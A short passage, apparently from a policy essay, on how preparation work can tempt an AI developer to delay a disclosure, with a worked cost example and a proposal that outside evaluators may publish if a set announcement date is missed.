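Preparation can also tempt a developer to wait too long. If preparation cuts *L* from 50 to 30 while *A* stays at 20, then with 1,000 insiders secrecy has to be worth only 1 a month, instead of 3, to justify waiting. To guard against this, the developer could set an announcement date when it first decides to wait, and give the outside evaluators the right to publish if it misses that date.
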